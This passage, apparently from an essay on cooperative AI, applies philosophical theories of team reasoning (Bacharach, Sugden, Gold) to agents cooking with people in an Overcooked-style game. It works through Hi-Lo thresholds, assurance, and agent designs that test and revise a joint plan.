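The comparison with self-play also has limits, because a self-play agent doesn't reason about a team. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that what makes an intention collective is the reasoning that produced it, so matching behaviour isn't enough. Suppose two people regularly compete for the same resource, and one always demands all of it while the other always backs down. Each does what is best for her given what the other does, and each expects the other's choice, but they aren't acting together. Similarly, two copies of a self-play agent may cook well together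 without either reasoning about what they should do as a team, because training fitted their actions to each other.

Self-play can get stuck at Lo-Lo, which team reasoning rules out. An agent that reasoned from team reasoning's premises could also check them. If its partner had walked past the onions five times, it could conclude that she wasn't following the plan. A self-play agent has no premises to check, so it keeps leaving onions unless it happened to learn otherwise in training.

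The coupled planner is better evidence about team reasoning, because it searches for the best joint plan and carries out its own half. It failed with the human proxy because it assumed its partner would do the same, whatever the partner had done so far. The experiments are therefore evidence against doing your part of the best plan when you have no reason to expect your partner to do theirs.

Gold and Sugden also discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman, who contrasts two kinds of cooperation. In the first, such as singing a duet, two people keep adjusting to each other, and each would help if the other ran into trouble. In the second, "pre-packaged cooperation", people agree on their roles in advance and then carry them out without further interaction. A self-play agent falls somewhere in between, because it reacts to its partner's moves, but only in ways that worked with a copy of itself.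 Gold and Sugden complain that Bratman never explains how the mutual adjustment works, so his account doesn't tell a designer how to build a better agent.

### Allowing for a partner who doesn't take part

Bacharach developed circumspect team reasoning for players who can't be sure that the others will take part. In Gold and Sugden's presentation, each member of the group takes part with probability $\omega$, independently of the others. A joint plan gives every member an action, but only those who take part follow it. The team reasoner works out how well each plan would do on average, given what the others will do if they don't take part. She then does her part of the plan with the highest average.

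Suppose an agent that is certain to take part plays Hi-Lo with a person who takes part with probability $w$ and otherwise plays Lo. The payoffs are 2 for Hi-Hi, 1 for Lo-Lo and 0 for a mismatch.

- If the plan is Hi-Hi, she plays Hi with probability $w$, so the plan earns $2w$ on average.
- If the plan is Lo-Lo, she plays Lo whether she takes part or not, so the plan earns 1.

Hi-Hi is therefore the better plan only if $w$ is above 1/2. But an agent that best-responds to its partner should play Hi whenever the probability that the partner plays Hi is above 1/3.

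The thresholds differ because the two methods make different assumptions about what the person does if the agent plays Lo. The best-response calculation holds the person's choice fixed, so if she was going to play Hi, an agent that plays Lo earns nothing. In circumspect reasoning, a person who takes part follows whichever plan is best, so she will play Lo if the best plan is Lo-Lo. At $w=0.4$, the circumspect agent chooses Lo and expects 1 point. But if she plays Hi with probability 0.4 whatever the agent does, Lo earns only 0.6 on average, and Hi would have earned 0.8.

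So in this range circumspect reasoning is the more cautious method, and it works only if the person makes the same calculation with the same $w$. Pacuit and Roy (2010) make this requirement explicit in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, where their formal version of Bacharach's theory starts all the players from the same probabilities about who belongs to which team. A program and a stranger have no obvious way to arrive at the same $w$.

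The methods agree if the safe option has the same payoff whatever the partner does. In the earlier example, the cautious plan always has a payoff of 3, and both methods give a threshold of 2/7. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) gives the general formula for a hunter who can catch a rabbit alone or a stag with help. If the stag is worth $s$, the rabbit $r$ and a failed stag hunt $q$, hunting the stag is the better choice when the probability of help is above $(r-q)/(s-q)$.

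### How much the threshold depends on the model

The figure of 1/2 depends on two assumptions that the original theory doesn't make. One is that the agent is certain to take part. Gold and Sugden apply $\omega$ to every member, including the one who is reasoning. If both players might drop out and play Lo, Hi-Hi is better when

$$2\omega^2+(1-\omega)^2>1,$$

which requires $\omega$ to be above 2/3. The threshold is higher because the plan can now fail on either side. A designer can make the program reliable, but this helps only if the person knows about it. If she thinks the agent is more likely than not to play Lo, circumspect reasoning tells her to play Lo too.

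The other assumption, that a person who doesn't take part plays Lo, is the worst case. Gold and Sugden work through the Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone reasoning as an individual does better by defecting whatever the other player does. In Hi-Lo, neither choice is always better, so the theory doesn't say what an individual reasoner will do. If she tossed a coin, Hi-Hi would earn $1+w$ on average and Lo-Lo half as much, so Hi would be the better plan however small $w$ was.

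In a computer simulation from *Simulation of Group Agency* (Noichl and Marx, 2023), team reasoners also settle on Hi once $\omega$ reaches 0.5. This doesn't confirm the calculation above, because the players in the simulation who don't team reason choose at random.

People choose Hi so often in the bare game that the exact threshold hardly matters there. Gold and Sugden report an experiment by the economist Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose Hi, both when it paid ten times as much as Lo and when the ratio was only 10 to 9. In the second game the circumspect threshold is 0.9, and 96% of the students chose Hi. (Not all of them need have been team reasoning, since other ways of thinking also lead to Hi.)

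A kitchen is harder, because the person has to discover the plan before she can do her part in it. In Bacharach's theory, $\omega$ is the probability that a player sees the game as a problem "for us". Gold mentions that Bacharach split it into two factors, the probability of identifying with the group and the probability of then reasoning as a team. A designer modelling a cook would need to add more factors, such as whether she has noticed the plan and whether she can carry it out. If there are three such conditions and each holds independently with probability 0.75, then $w$, the probability that all three hold, is only about 0.42.

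If the agent knows that its partner won't take part in team reasoning, the theory takes a simpler form, which Bacharach called restricted team reasoning. Those who do take part choose the best plan for the whole group, given what the rest will do. With two players, only the agent takes part. In a common-payoff game, its best plan is the best response to its partner, so team reasoning and best response lead to the same choice when the partner is certain not to take part.

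### Reason to believe

In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden holds that a player acts as a team member only if she has assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle, which takes more than a favourable probability. Gold and Sugden call this mutually assured team reasoning. To act on a joint plan, she needs reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its goal and reason in this same way. She also needs reason to believe that they have reason to believe this about her, and so on. A player has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she already accepts, using rules of inference she also accepts.

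The requirement may look circular because the reasoning refers to itself. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty in which each country commits itself by ratifying, but the commitment takes effect only once enough countries have ratified.

Sugden sets this condition mainly because he doesn't want team reasoning to leave anyone worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator loses while the other player gains. Bacharach accepts this risk, and Gold points out that his team reasoner may cooperate and then find that her partner has defected. In a common-payoff game, neither player can gain at the other's expense. If the agent leaves onions on the counter and nobody takes them, both cooks lose the same number of points. This weakens the case for requiring assurance in the kitchen, although wasted work is still a good reason to want some.

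Gold and Colman interpret Sugden's condition as requiring $\omega=1$. Read literally, this would rule out team reasoning with almost any person, since nobody is certain to do her part. But experience can give an agent reason to believe that a person will do her part, though never certainty. If a cook has taken every onion for the past minute, the agent has reason to believe that she will take the next one, even though she might not.

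Several things could give an agent and a person reason to believe that the other will do her part:

- An announcement. Gold and Colman give the example of a message over a loudspeaker that both players hear.
- A promise or some other public commitment.
- A shared practice. Gold and Sugden's example is a population in which people generally give strangers directions when asked.
- Past rounds in which both players did their parts.

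What a person tells the agent should be more credible in common-payoff games than in games like the stag hunt, provided that the person really shares the goal. Gold and Colman report an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that talk before a game can be worthless. In his version of the stag hunt, each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, even if she plans to go after a hare herself, so saying "let's hunt the stag" reveals nothing about her plans. In Hi-Lo, a player who intends to play Lo wants her partner to play Lo too, so she has no reason to say "Hi". Similarly, a cook who says "pass me the onions" and then ignores them only lowers her own score. Most of the cooking experiments gave people no way to talk to the agent, which removed the easiest source of assurance.

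The agent's behaviour also has to give its partner reason to believe that it will do its part. A person who has never seen the agent use the counter has no reason to wait there. Even if the agent intends to pass onions, it hasn't met Sugden's condition until she can tell that it will.

### Three agents at the counter

Suppose an agent is beside the onions in Counter Circuit and a person is beside the pots. The agent can pass onions over the counter or carry them round, and she can take onions from the counter or carry her own. These are invented numbers of soups per round:

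| | She takes onions from the counter | She carries her own |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes | 6 | 2 |
| Agent carries | 2 | 4 |

Each number is 2 more than twice the matching Hi-Lo payoff, so the thresholds are still 1/2 and 1/3. Let $w$ now be the probability that she would take onions if the agent passed them. If there are no onions on the counter, she carries her own.

One kind of agent always does its part of the ideal plan, so it passes onions throughout the round. The pair makes 6 soups if the person takes them and 2 if she doesn't. This design is the right choice when she has agreed to the plan or is very likely to follow it. The agent is also easy to predict, which gives her a chance to work out the plan and join in. But it doesn't adapt to what she does, so if she keeps carrying her own onions, the agent's onions pile up on the counter until the round ends.

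Another design uses a best response to a human model. Suppose the designer recorded people who nearly always carried their onions, so the model predicts that she will too. The agent carries as well, and the pair makes 4 soups. This agent doesn't need her to team reason or even to notice the better plan. If the model is right, no other policy could do better with her. But if she would have taken onions from the counter, the agent never finds out, because it never leaves any there. She carries her own, which seems to confirm the model.

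A third design keeps the team's goal but chooses the best plan given what she is likely to do, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose $w$ is 0.4. Passing for the whole round would earn 3.6 soups on average, less than the 4 from carrying, so an agent that had to commit to one plan at the start should carry. But the agent can instead put down one onion and watch whether she picks it up. Suppose a person who would follow the plan picks it up 90% of the time, anyone else picks it up 20% of the time because it is handy, and the team loses 0.3 of a soup if the onion is ignored.

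If she takes the onion, the probability that she is following the plan rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.2}=0.75,$$

which is above 1/2, so the agent goes on passing. If she ignores it, the probability falls to about 0.08 and the agent carries from then on. The designs compare as follows:

| Agent | She would take the onions | She always carries her own | Average at $w=0.4$ |
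|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Expects her to carry | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tries one onion, then decides | 5.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

(The last row is a little too pessimistic. It assumes that an agent misled by the first onion goes on passing to the end, when it would really notice the pile on the counter.)

With these numbers, the trial is worth making if $w$ is between about 0.27 and 0.86. Below that range the agent should just carry, and above it, just pass. Because the agent can revise its plan, it can try the better plan even with people who are more likely than not to ignore that plan. The trial could be worth even more if seeing an onion on the counter makes a person think of passing for the first time.

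The third design requires the agent to have a rough idea of $w$ and of how often people pick up an onion for some other reason. Noichl and Marx point out a similar difficulty in Hi-Lo, where a player can't learn how her partner reasons from a single result, because someone choosing at random could have produced it too. In a real kitchen, the agent would also have to compare many plans instead of two.

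Revising a plan can also undermine assurance. If the agent passes onions for ten seconds, carries them for ten and then tries passing again, the person can't rely on finding any at the counter and has good reason to carry her own. Something similar may have happened in Coordination Ring, where people found the COLE agent harder to predict than its rival. An agent should therefore revise its plan rarely and, where possible, tell its partner when it does.

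### What best response leaves out

The case for starting from the team's best plan is clearest when the agent and the person are both carrying onions but would both prefer to pass them. Carrying is the best response to a partner who carries, and each takes the other's carrying as evidence that they should carry too. The agent's regret doesn't reveal the problem, because it is zero as long as the partner carries. An agent that relies on best response can therefore settle for carrying (Lo) with a person who would gladly have passed (Hi).

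A defender of best response can rightly say that the human model was too poor. If it included how she reacts to an onion on the counter, the best response would be to put one there. In a common-payoff game, the third design amounts to a best response to that richer model. But the designer has to know which reactions to include, and recordings of people who never found an onion on the counter can't show what they would have done with one. The designer, or the agent, learns what to find out about her by looking for the best joint plan first.

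Noichl and Marx's simulation gives the defender some support. They placed 100 simulated players on a grid and had them play Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. The team reasoners adjusted their estimate of $\omega$ to whatever had worked well. They did well in Hi-Lo against individual reasoners who learned nothing about their neighbours. In another version, the individual reasoners could also learn and took into account that some players team reason. They then played Hi-Lo exactly as the team reasoners did, so the team reasoners lost their advantage.

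An agent can therefore do well in Hi-Lo without team reasoning if it knows that its partner uses it. But at least one player needs a reason to choose Hi that doesn't depend on predicting the other, because if both players only try to predict each other, Lo-Lo is as stable as Hi-Hi. The agent can often rely on a person to have that reason in a game as simple as Hi-Lo, but not in a kitchen where the person hasn't seen the better plan.

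### Whose goal is it?

An objection to team reasoning is that the person may not share the team's goal. The score is based on soups, so an agent that reasons from it concludes that passing onions is best for "us". But the person may enjoy cooking whole soups by herself, or may not want to spend the round standing at the pots while a program decides what reaches her. The agent would still be right about how the two of them could score highest, but she wouldn't have adopted that as a shared goal.

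Bacharach and Sugden give different accounts of team reasoning. For Bacharach, a player who identifies with the group takes on its goal and pursues it even if others don't. Gold explains that Bacharach expected a team's goal to favour any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none, but offered this as a hypothesis to test. He also allowed for teams whose goal requires a member to sacrifice herself. Sugden requires a joint plan to benefit every member by her own standards. On his account, a team reasoner is ready to do her part, but she does not want the goal pursued regardless of what the others do.

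Sugden's view is better suited to an agent that works with people, because it doesn't allow the agent to press on with "our" plan when its partner has shown no interest in it. It also requires the designer to find out whether the plan is good for her. In an experiment that pays people for every soup, the designer has some reason to think it is. At home or at work there may be no such measure, and the agent would be assuming that the plan benefits her, which is what makes the two of them a team.

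One way to establish a shared goal is to make an offer, which the other person can decline. Gold and Sugden quote notes by Bacharach about suggestions such as "Would you like to dance?" Bacharach thought that such a suggestion could lead the other person to see the situation as something for "us" to do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a group by openly committing themselves to it, so for her the same question would be the first step towards an agreement.

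An onion on the counter is a similar but less clear offer. She may take it just because she needed an onion, or leave it because she didn't see it. An agent that can speak would do better to ask whether she wants the onions passed to her. It would learn about both her goal and her plan from her answer, and she would learn from the question what the agent is ready to do.
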